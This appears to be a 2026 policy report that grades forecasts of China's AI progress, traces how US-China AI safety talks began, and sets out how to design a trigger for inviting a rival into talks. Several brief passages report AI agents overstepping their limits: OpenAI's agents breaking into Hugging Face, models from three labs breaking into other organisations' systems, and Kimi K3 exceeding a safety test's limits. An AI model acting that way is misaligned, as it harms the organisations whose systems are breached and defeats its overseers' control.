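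Metaculus opened two narrower questions in January 2024. *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2024) stood at 81% and resolved as yes within five weeks. *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether a Chinese company would train such a model on American cloud computers before 2025. The crowd gave that a 15% chance, and it resolved as no.

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
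|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab in a non-democracy before 2026 | 85% | yes | 0.02 |
| Frontier lab in China before 2026 | 83% | yes | 0.03 |
| Frontier Chinese model before 2027 | 81% | yes | 0.04 |
| Chinese frontier model trained on US cloud before 2025 | 15% | no | 0.02 |
| China's gap grows as the technology matures (forum post) | 80% | shrunk so far | 0.64 if judged today |

The four Metaculus scores average under 0.03, which is excellent, but they overstate the crowd's accuracy because they use the last forecast, which people could revise as news came in. Metaculus also publishes a "baseline" score averaged over the time a question was open, on which a steady 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100. The crowd earned 40.4 on the cloud question. A steady 15% would have earned about 77, so the crowd's typical forecast over the year must have been nearer 34%, which would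 give a Brier score of about 0.11. On the China question the crowd earned only 25.5, where a steady 83% would have earned 73, although the question's early resolution makes that figure harder to interpret.

The other problem is the word "frontier". The question about a Chinese frontier model resolved in February 2024, three months before any Chinese model passed GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, so it can't have required a model as good as the best American one. The crowd correctly predicted that Chinese companies would soon join the small group building very large models, but these questions don't show whether it expected China to take the lead.

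One forecast with a probability is still open. Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for global risks, gives a 73% chance, with a range of 65% to 80%, that a Chinese model will score at least 160 on Epoch AI's index by March 2027. The forecast will score 0.07 if this happens and 0.53 if it doesn't. In April, the group's average forecast for when an open model would reach the level of Mythos Preview was 15 December 2026. How the two forecasts fit together depends on what "Mythos-level" means. GLM-5.3 arguably reached that level in August for building cyberattacks, but no Chinese model had reached 160 on Epoch's general index when Sentinel made the 73% forecast.

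### DeepSeek R1 and the State of AI Report

When people say that forecasters missed China's rise in AI, they usually have R1 in mind. DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025, about four weeks after V3, the model it was built from. One LessWrong commenter recalled that almost nobody had heard of the company before V3. Anyone who expected strong Chinese progress would have had to predict that some unknown company would do something great at some unknown time, which sounds like a poor forecast even when it is right.

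But one published forecast had described the event quite closely. The State of AI Report, an annual review from the investment firm Air Street Capital, makes about ten predictions each year and grades the previous year's. In October 2024 it predicted that an open alternative to OpenAI's o1 would beat o1 on a range of reasoning benchmarks within a year. R1 did so within three months, according to the report's *The Calls We Got Right*. The prediction didn't mention China, which may be why people forget it.

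DeepSeek reported that R1 narrowly beat o1, scoring 79.8% against 79.2% on a set of competition maths problems, 97.3% against 96.4% on MATH-500, and 49.2% against 48.9% on SWE-bench Verified. That last benchmark has 500 tasks, so the gap is one or two tasks. o1 stayed ahead on some other benchmarks. R1 had roughly matched a model OpenAI first previewed four months earlier. That surprised anyone who believed in a lead of two or three years, but a four-month lag is well within the range Epoch AI has measured since.

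The State of AI Report's whole forecasting record is available, which makes it better evidence than a list of famous quotations. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 predictions since 2018. It did best on what companies and researchers would do, and badly on governments and deals. The full list in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) contains six graded predictions that name China, and they follow the same pattern. The two hits are about Chinese laboratories, and the four misses are about acquisitions, blocked takeovers, defence start-ups and the trade war over chips. The trade-war prediction was early. The report marked it wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American policy.

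The most recent hit is doubtful. The October 2025 prediction was that a Chinese lab would overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard such as LMArena or Artificial Analysis. Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) shortened it to "A Chinese lab tops a global leaderboard". In July 2026 the State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* said that the lead had to cover broad ability and last beyond routine updates, and that a win on a narrow subtask would not count. Three months later the State of AI Report graded the prediction a hit because Kimi K3 had come first on WebDev Arena, which ranks models only on building web pages.

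By the July standard, this is a partial hit at best. The generous grade is probably a lapse, since the report's self-grading is usually strict. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025) quotes researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thought the previous year's score of five out of ten could fairly have been seven or eight. Still, the grade shows how easily the meaning of "leads" can change between a forecast and its grading, even when the forecaster has written the standard down.

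### AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland, with colleagues at the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop through 2027. Its leading American and Chinese AI companies, OpenBrain and DeepCent, are fictional. The scenario has more numbers about China than almost any other forecast of its kind. For mid-2026 it puts China about six months behind OpenBrain's best models, with about 12% of the world's AI computing power.

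Both numbers were close. CAISI measured a lag of about six months for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and Epoch AI's estimates put China's share of computing power at 9% or 10%. The forecast was easier to make than the ones from 2023 because R1 had already been released, but many people writing in spring 2025 made less accurate forecasts.

The political predictions in the same passage have not come true. In the scenario, by mid-2026 the Chinese state creates a secure zone at a nuclear power station, where researchers will eventually move, and one collective uses almost half of China's AI computing power. In the autumn of 2026, Chinese developers were still separate, competing companies, and there was no public sign of a merger on that scale. Like the State of AI Report, the forecast predicted engineering progress well but the government's response badly.

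The AI Futures Project has graded only the 2025 part of the scenario, so the Chinese steps, which fall in 2026, have no grades yet. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that the top American companies were within two months of one another, whereas the scenario had the leader three to nine months ahead.

### How many chips Huawei would make in 2025

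On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could produce "at or below 200,000" Ascend AI chips that year. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) describes the estimate as a response to lawmakers worried that China was gaining ground.

Huawei made about four times as many. Epoch AI estimates 800,000, and the market research firm IDC counted about 812,000 shipped, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia's lead shrinks*. Other forecasters had come close:

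| Forecast of Huawei's 2025 output | Chips | Share of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler, June 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | a quarter or less |
| Mizuho Securities, May 2025 | 700,000 | about seven-eighths |
| Wall Street Journal, spring 2025 | over 800,000 | about all |
| SemiAnalysis, later in 2025 | 805,000 | about all |

The Mizuho figure comes from TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). The Wall Street Journal's comes from TrendForce, which also reported a similar figure of 200,000 from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick's figure seems to have included smartphone chips, which would make it even further off. SemiAnalysis had the advantage of forecasting a year that was already well under way.

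The official error probably came from counting only what Chinese factories could make from scratch. Mizuho estimated that only about 30% of the 910C chips from SMIC's lines worked, and a forecaster who started from that figure would reach a low number. But Huawei didn't depend on those lines. According to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, SemiAnalysis found that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million processors made by Taiwan's TSMC. Each 910C uses two, so that was enough for more than 1.4 million chips. Epoch AI says a teardown of the 910C found TSMC processors and Korean memory inside.

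Kessler's estimate was wrong as an answer to Congress's question, which was how many chips Chinese companies would get, though it might be partly right if his phrase "production capacity" is read narrowly. Counting only the flagship 910C doesn't make the estimate right either. The Japan Times (2025) reported a plan for 600,000 in 2026, roughly double the 2025 level, which implies about 300,000 in 2025.

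Comparing Kessler's figure with the previous year's shipments would have raised doubts. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had shipped 507,000 chips in 2024, so the figure implied a fall of about 60% in a year of heavy Chinese investment. Kessler also ran the controls, and a low number suggested that they worked. In the same testimony, though, Kessler warned against "a false sense of security" and said that China was catching up quickly.

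Another official rated China's AI more highly that week. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* also quotes David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, who said that China was only three to six months behind in AI. Epoch AI puts the average gap at seven months and the shortest at four, so Sacks slightly understated China's lag.

### The record in one table

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
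|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Kai-Fu Lee | China matches or passes the US in several applied fields within five years | leading general models in 2023 were American | too vague to score |
| 2018 | State of AI Report | a Chinese lab makes a significant breakthrough within a year | Chinese labs won a vision contest and set a training speed record | right, but an easy test |
| July 2019 | Jeffrey Ding | China's AI strength is exaggerated | no Chinese model has topped Epoch AI's index since it began | right in direction, too vague to score |
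| March 2021 | US National Security Commission on AI | China could take the lead within ten years if trends continue | open until 2031 | too conditional to score |
| Early 2023 | forum post | 80% that China's gap grows | shrank from 14 months to four to eight | 0.64 so far |
| May 2023 | Metaculus | 83% for a frontier lab in China before 2026 | yes, May 2024 | 0.03 |
| June 2023 | Foreign Affairs essay | China's AI prowess is an illusion | a Chinese model passed GPT-4 11 months later | too vague to score |
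| Early 2024 | Nathan Barnard | "very unlikely" to mount a meaningful challenge | China follows by months | too vague to score, looks wrong so far |
| May 2024 | Eric Schmidt | US lead is two or three years | 14 months at the time | wrong |
| October 2024 | State of AI Report | an open model beats o1 within a year | R1, in three months | right |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | China six months behind in mid-2026, with 12% of compute | about six months, 9% to 10% | right |
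| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | the Chinese state pools almost half the country's AI compute by mid-2026 | no sign of it | wrong so far |
| June 2025 | Jeffrey Kessler | Huawei makes 200,000 chips or fewer in 2025 | about 800,000 | wrong by a factor of four |
| June 2025 | David Sacks | China is three to six months behind | seven months on average | slightly too short |
| October 2025 | State of AI Report | a Chinese lab overtakes on a major leaderboard within a year | first on web pages only | partial, though graded a hit |
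| 2026 | Sentinel | 73% that a Chinese model reaches 160 on Epoch AI's index by March 2027 | open | 0.07 or 0.53 |

### Did forecasters consistently underrate China?

A LessWrong post from mid-2025, *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, accuses the forum's leading writers of being confidently wrong about Chinese AI, always in the same direction, and of never admitting it. The accusation matters beyond the forum because people who work on AI safety read LessWrong, and some of them advise governments. If they assumed that only Western companies counted, their case for an American slowdown rested on a mistake.

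The post supports the charge with a few quotations. Connor Leahy, who founded the AI safety company Conjecture, said there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". Another user wrote that China had neither the resources nor the desire to compete on artificial general intelligence. The post also quotes Barnard's forecast.

Leahy replied that the remark was true when made two years earlier, when American companies alone were driving the race. He compared the complaint to blaming someone for saying in 2006 that there was no recession. This defence is only half convincing, because a statement about risk is about the future, and people relied on the remark as a forecast. But Leahy also accepted that others had since joined the race, an admission the post had said nobody would make.

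The journalist Garrison Lovely had a better answer. A member of the commission behind a long government report had told Reuters that China was racing towards general AI. Lovely pointed out that the report contained no evidence for this, but expressly did not claim the opposite. Lovely wrote that R1 and V3 were impressive but hadn't moved the frontier forward. When the post's author asked what evidence would change Lovely's mind, Lovely said it would be the state pooling computing power in the way *AI 2027* describes. The author rejected this test and said that China had obviously caught up already, a standard by which nobody could ever have been right to doubt it.

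A more basic flaw is that the author selected the list for misses. It has only one entry under good predictions, and it omits the Metaculus crowd's 83% forecast and the State of AI Report's prediction about o1. Some people were certainly wrong, but the list can't show how often forecasters underrated China, because nobody knows how many forecasts the author left out.

Several replies also said that the listed forecasts were about China leading, whereas China had followed. One commenter asked whether anybody had ever suggested that China couldn't follow quickly. Some people had. A commenter under Barnard's post wrote that the best Chinese labs weren't as good as second-tier American ones and could catch up soon only by stealing. Another asked how China could possibly catch up by 2026 without advanced chips. But others in the same discussion expected China to match an American breakthrough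 within about a year, and on present evidence they were closer to right.

The charge is right about speed, since most of the prominent wrong forecasts between 2023 and early 2025 were too low, and the official chip estimate continued the pattern. It is wrong about the lead, on which the sceptics have been right every year. In the same thread, the post's author overestimated China by declaring that it was "now in the lead", which wasn't true on Epoch AI's index then and hasn't been since.

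### Errors that recur

The most common error is inferring the quality of a country's models from its access to chips. Schmidt's estimate, the 2023 forum post and much of the discussion under Barnard's post all rest on this inference. A forecast based on chips alone would have put China about three times as far behind as it has been. One commenter under Barnard's post explained why in advance. The leading developer spends only a small part of its country's computing power on its best model, so a country with a tenth as much can still pool enough for one large training run once it learns the method.

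Forecasters on both sides have relied on national statistics. The high forecasts of 2018 to 2021 used China's patents, papers and data, and Barnard's low forecast used income per head. A frontier model needs a few hundred very good researchers and enough chips. It is hard to tell from national statistics whether one company has them, so DeepSeek would have been hard to spot in any of these figures.

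Claims about what China wants have been no better. "No interest in competing" and "racing towards AGI" are both claims about intentions, and forecasters rarely say what evidence would show whether they are true. American analysts had similar trouble judging which countries wanted nuclear weapons.

Forecasts of plain numbers with a public trend have gone much better. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, predicted a year ahead what benchmark scores would be at the end of 2025. The median forecast for a set of very hard maths problems was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The big error was in hacking, where they predicted 62% on professional security puzzles and the best model scored 82%, partly because many expected companies to avoid publishing alarming scores. This matters for forecasts about Chinese models because hacking is also where their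 lag has shrunk fastest.

The survey's probability forecasts were much less accurate than its forecasts of benchmark scores. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time.

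Forecasters can use the average lag as a baseline. If China stays seven months behind, its best model a year from now will be about as good as the best American model five months from now. A forecaster who instead assumed that the 14-month lag of May 2024 would persist would not have expected a model like R1 until well into 2025. One who extrapolated from the narrow gap of January 2025 would have expected a Chinese lead by the summer.

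## Trace what brought China into AI talks in 2026

Forecasters have been worse at predicting what governments will do than what engineers will build. The US-China talks on AI in 2026 are the best recent case of governments changing course. When the two sides agreed to the talks in May, China had not crossed any threshold either side had announced. AI seems to have been put on the agenda because of an American model, and the timing of the meetings seems to have been set by the trade calendar.

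### One meeting in Geneva, then a long gap

In San Francisco in November 2023, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold official AI talks, as Fudan University recounts. Their officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. According to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the United States sent technical experts who wanted to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy officials who wanted Washington to lift export controls. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* gives a similar account and adds that the Americans explicitly raised the possibility that China would misuse AI.

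The Geneva talks had limited success. Biden and Xi later agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons (Chen, 2026, *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*), but officials held no second round. After Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, the two governments mostly argued about chips.

Researchers and companies kept meeting unofficially. Geopolitechs, whose writer took part in some of these exchanges, reported that Chinese participants talked mainly about chip restrictions, the registration of models with regulators, and content rules. The Americans talked about models that deceive their users or escape control. Some Chinese participants asked why a country without a federal AI law should lead a conversation about safety.

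### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. On 24 April a US Treasury official told reporters that AI, including the threat from criminals and terrorists, would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi in Beijing the next month. According to Reuters' *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading the US side by 6 May, and Beijing had not yet named a counterpart.

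Bessent told CNBC on 14 May, during the summit, that he expected the two sides to set up a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state" attackers (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He also called it "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead, and doubted that there would be any talks if China were ahead.

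The written results on AI were limited. The White House fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), listed aircraft, soybeans, rare earths, Iran and North Korea but left out AI. Two days later, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson confirmed that the leaders had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, 2026). A forecast question would therefore have resolved as yes in May if it accepted a Chinese announcement, but as no if it required an American one.

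Bessent said that month that meetings could start within four to eight weeks, but they took at least 16 to start. In July five people told Reuters that the talks would take place in September and Beijing was still deciding which ministries to send. Analysts expected the Chinese side to ask about Mythos, how Washington would control the release of later models, and possible American restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Chinese authorities were meanwhile considering limits on foreign access to China's strongest models.

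### New York, Washington and Shenzhen

On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who runs economic policy, in New York. The American side proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The US agencies had made their accusations of distillation less than two weeks earlier, but these evidently did not stop the meeting.

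Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Trump had told the United Nations that week that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September he posted about AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China took the same position. Hours later Xi stood beside Trump and called for AI to remain under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, took this as an early sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy differed.

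The two governments published matching terms on 25 and 26 September, establishing a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreeing to set up a channel for AI incidents. The texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) differ slightly. The White House version uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and sets the next exchange for "by November 2026", whereas the Chinese version has "AI" and "in November 2026". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

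A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian that time had been too short and that specific issues would wait until November. The account listed three issues in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wrote that China and the United States should agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control; settle which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what happens when someone fails to report; and bring more countries into the discussion.

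Bessent described the American plan in a speech on 10 November. The two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to keep human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days after the speech, the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented computing power.

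Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for more coordination against AI safety risks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the wider summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

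A day later Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should take part in any military decision that involves AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the 2024 understanding well beyond nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account includes only Xi's general call for human control, not a military commitment, so for now Bessent is the only source for the claim.

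### What is settled and what is open

| Subject | Public position by early December 2026 | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | both governments have established it | date, delegations and agenda of the next round |
| Incident channel | both have agreed to set it up | what counts as an incident, who staffs it, what follows an alert |
| Tests before release | Bessent expects an exchange of best practices | any shared test, or any duty to run one |
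| Military use | Bessent reports agreement on human involvement | a matching Chinese text |
| Global rules | Trump opposes them | China's wish to involve more countries |
| Chips | American limits remain and have tightened | Xi's request to loosen them |

The incident channel is the most concrete result, but its terms are vague. Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would answer an alert or what would happen next. Under these terms, an outsider can't tell whether the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would have required a call to Beijing.

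Older channels between the United States and China have a poor record. In 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the new channel could work even without strategic trust, because the two sides need only accept that they share vulnerabilities. Sun wants named contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, doubts that the governments would use the channel well. The companies that would notice most incidents first have no part in it so far.

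The United States did not trade chips for safety promises, a bargain Singer thought Washington should refuse in 2026 as it had in 2024. Neither side accepted inspections. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had asked the UN Security Council on 23 September for a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, followed by ways for governments to check each other's commitments and a global alert system. Washington and Beijing took up only a two-country version of the alert system.

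### Has the dialogue met?

When the dialogue began depends on whether the New York talks count as its first meeting. China's Commerce Ministry described them as the first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and both governments called the November session the "next" one. Yet on 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the new dialogue would hold its first meeting, as if New York had only been preparation. The Chinese spokesperson referred the question to the responsible department without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

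With six days left in November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the next round as due that month. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that it took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so a lenient judge could count the leaders' conversation there as that round. A stricter and better rule would require officials below the leaders to meet on AI and at least one government to confirm the meeting.

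Six months passed between the San Francisco agreement and the Geneva talks, and four between the Beijing summit and the New York talks. These delays are a rough guide, but they suggest that forecasts of the next round should allow much more time than officials promise. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which gives both sides a reason to hold a round before then or announce one there.

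### Four explanations and their dates

A cause is much easier to rule out by its date than to confirm. Events after the mid-May Beijing summit cannot have started the talks, though they may have shaped the September terms.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Before the May agreement | Before the September terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 7 April | yes | yes |
| CAISI puts DeepSeek's V4 Pro eight months behind | early May | yes | yes |
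| Moonshot releases Kimi K3 | 16 July | no | yes |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July | no | yes |
| UK AISI estimates a hacking lag of four to seven months | June or later | no | unclear |
| Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 14 August | no | yes |
| Qiushi publishes its essay on AI risk | November | no | no |

**A leap in American hacking ability**, in the form of Anthropic's Mythos model, fits the dates best. Washington had shown little interest in official AI talks for more than a year, and then a Treasury official raised them 17 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. Bessent said he was worried about non-state attackers, which is also what frightened the banks about Mythos, and the Treasury was already working with the 11 largest American banks on repairs.

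Chinese views changed as well. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says she thinks Mythos at least partly drove the momentum before the summit. By Lee's account, Beijing first treated the model as hype or a pretext for shutting China out, then began to worry that American companies would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese telecom and logistics networks stayed exposed.

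That is good circumstantial evidence, but still an inference. Bessent talked about Mythos in the May interview without giving it as the reason for the talks, and both sides had planned the summit anyway. The case is also a problem for basing an invitation on China's lag. Mythos was an American advance, so it temporarily left China further behind. A trigger based on the lag would have weighed against talks in the same month that Washington began preparing them.

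The American reasoning looks closer to the harm test. Geopolitechs argues that if the United States restricts access to Mythos-level models and China does not, criminals can get equivalent models from China. It adds that reviewing American models before release would help Chinese companies catch up, so Washington has a reason to want them to slow down too.

The best-known evidence that **China's lag was narrowing** came too late to have influenced the May summit. Kimi K3 appeared two months afterward, and UK AISI's measurement covers a model released in June. CAISI's estimate from early May did not show narrowing. But Washington had already heard predictions that China would catch up, and officials may have acted on those. Amodei told CNBC that Chinese models might be six to twelve months behind Mythos, and Eric Schmidt put the gap at about six months.

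Each side says the other entered talks out of weakness. Bessent said Beijing was interested because of the American lead. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had called for talks because it feared losing that lead, particularly after China signed up AI partners in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times (2026). The Shanghai signings came two months after the Beijing summit, so the Chinese account doesn't fit the timeline. Bessent's account does, but he had an obvious interest in presenting the talks as a product of American strength.

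The lag could have mattered more in September. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which had strong hacking scores, five weeks before Bessent proposed the notification system. But Reuters had reported in July that talks were planned for September, so that summer's Chinese models could have influenced only what the two sides discussed. In November, Bessent mentioned "dangerous" Chinese models as a reason for American companies to stay ahead, not as a reason for more talks.

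The trade talks explain when the AI talks happened and who took part. Bessent and He also lead the economic negotiations, and China's Commerce Ministry described the New York dialogue as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. Officials met on AI, or hoped to, just before each leaders' summit. The one-year trade truce was due to expire in November, and the leaders have extended it only to 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Both governments therefore had reasons to produce a positive result, and an AI channel requires little of either side.

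But the calendar can't explain why AI safety joined the agenda in 2026. The two governments made a trade truce in autumn 2025, after talks that covered chips at length, but didn't start an AI dialogue then. The trade link is more useful for forecasting the next meeting. If the truce collapses in January, the AI talks could easily collapse with it, however capable Chinese models are by then.

**Worry about losing control of AI**

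Xi used almost the same phrase about human control in September and November. The November 2026 essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, says frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

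The essay appeared six months after the Beijing summit, so it can't have caused the talks, but it may reflect a worry that officials already held in private or one that grew during the summer. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists the incidents that followed the May agreement. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organisations' systems, and Kimi K3 went beyond the limits of a safety test. These incidents may explain why the September deal took the form of an incident channel, and Kimi K3 gave Beijing an example involving a Chinese model.

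However, loss of control was on the list before the summer. The Wall Street Journal reported in early May that the talks might cover AI models behaving unexpectedly, which suggests that at least one government was already concerned. It was probably the American government, since Chinese participants in the unofficial meetings had shown more interest in chips and content rules. The October list of topics is a better sign of real Chinese concern, because under it both sides would define a serious loss of control and set consequences for failing to report one. A draft definition from Chinese officials at the next round would be much stronger evidence than a slogan or an essay.

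## Write the trigger and test it

Neither Washington nor Beijing had a rule for when to start official AI talks in 2026, so an American model and the trade calendar largely determined the timing. A trigger sets such a rule in advance. Its writers have to choose what to measure, who measures it, how sure the members must be before they act, and what they then offer.

### Rating the indicators

| Indicator | How early it moves | How precisely outsiders can measure it | How easily the rival can fake or hide it | How closely it tracks harm |
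|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model lag | late, because testers need a finished model | within two or three months | easy to inflate on public tests; holding models back hides it | closely, if the tests cover the danger |
| Compute stock | months before new models | within a factor of about two | chips are easy to hide, large sites are not | loosely for misuse, closely for limits on data centres |
| Chip access | one to two years before new models | well for legal sales, badly for smuggling | smuggling hides part, and the leader controls much of the rest | loosely |
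| Talent | several years before new models | well, for people who publish | a developer can stop publishing | very loosely |

The earlier an indicator moves, the less closely it is tied to harm, so different indicators should trigger different steps. Growth in compute or chip access can trigger preparation, such as choosing testers and drafting terms, and a short lag can trigger the offer itself. Talent counts aren't much use for either step, because nobody can convert them into months.

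### One trigger for each danger

CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind the American frontier overall but only four months behind in hacking. A general trigger mixes hacking with subjects like competition maths, where Chinese models score almost as well as American ones but a high score poses no danger. Separate triggers for each capability avoid this, and hacking is the easiest to start with because CAISI and UK AISI already measure the lag there.

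Biology is harder because, although models can already design working viral genomes and outperform virologists on questions about laboratory problems, there appears to be no public estimate of China's lag. The evidence of those abilities is research cited by IFP, a Washington think tank, in its 2026 report on automated AI research. CAISI measured how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. The model answered more often than American models did, which is evidence of weak safeguards, not ability.

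Governments can run such tests in secret. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the US nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. They could test Chinese open-weight models the same way, without needing permission to download them.

The hardest danger to measure is AI that speeds up AI research, because the evidence is held inside companies. Testers disagree even about American developers. IFP reports that Anthropic's own benchmarking shows faster growth in ability since the Mythos models, whereas Epoch AI's showed no speed-up as of August 2026. Outsiders would have even less evidence about a Chinese developer. Compute is probably the best substitute measure, since a company needs chips to run thousands of automated researchers.

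### A fixed score or a lag

A trigger can be set at a fixed level of ability, such as the 57% that Mythos Preview scored on ExploitBench, or at a lag behind the leader, such as six months. A fixed level suits the harm test, and a lag suits the head-start test.

Both kinds of trigger are safer than a gap measured in points. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale of AI capability works like a thermometer, on which each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. In Epoch AI's data, for example, the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones since January 2026 by an average of eight points, or four months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also roughly eight points apart, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. A lag in months avoids this problem, because testers only have to say which American model a Chinese one matches. They can still disagree about that,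 because the ranking depends on the tests.

The lag also changes from day to day. It is shortest when a new Chinese model comes out, then grows by a month every month until the next one. If a country releases a model every three months, each six months behind on its first day, its lag swings between six and nine months. The rule therefore has to specify when to measure. The trend lines that scaling01 prefers smooth out the swings but are slow to show a sudden leap. Measuring on release day is better for a trigger because the members want to catch such leaps.

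### One indicator or several

Members can act when any one of several indicators crosses its threshold, or only when all of them do. Suppose two indicators err independently, and each goes off in 10% of the cases where the rival isn't yet dangerous and fails to go off in 30% of the cases where it is. If either one is enough, the members get a false alarm 19% of the time and miss a dangerous rival 9% of the time. If they require both, false alarms fall to 1% but misses rise to 51%.

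Requiring agreement therefore makes sense only where a false alarm is very harmful. The calculation also assumes that the indicators' errors are independent, which is doubtful. Undetected smuggling, for example, makes both the compute stock and chip access look smaller than they are.

### Who does the measuring

CAISI is the obvious candidate, because it has more experience of testing advanced models than any other American agency. But Asia Society describes a mismatch in both the United States and China between the bodies that can evaluate models and those that have authority. CAISI can't order a company to do anything, and China has no single body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of advanced models. CAISI's position is also insecure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations.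 CAISI still published reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, so the pause wasn't complete, but a trigger that relies on one agency's reports will fail if officials block them.

An executive order from the same month sets up a classified hacking benchmark to determine which American models count as "covered frontier models". Secret tests are hard to game, but if the trigger relied on one, China could not know what would bring an invitation, and the other members could not check whether one was due.

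It would be better to name three testers in advance, at least one of them outside government, and use the median of their results. If they report lags of 8, 6 and 1.5 months, the median is 6. The average is just over 5, so using it would let one outlier set off a six-month trigger. The testers should also choose their benchmarks before seeing any results, as CAISI did for V4 Pro.

### How sure to be before acting

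Members can only estimate the probability, p, that a rival has crossed the line. If they invite a rival that hasn't crossed it, they suffer the loss from a false alarm, A, which includes the information they give away and the bargaining power they use up. If they leave out a rival that has crossed it, they suffer the loss from a miss, M.

Waiting has an expected cost of p × M, and inviting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A. Inviting is cheaper when

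p > A / (A + M).

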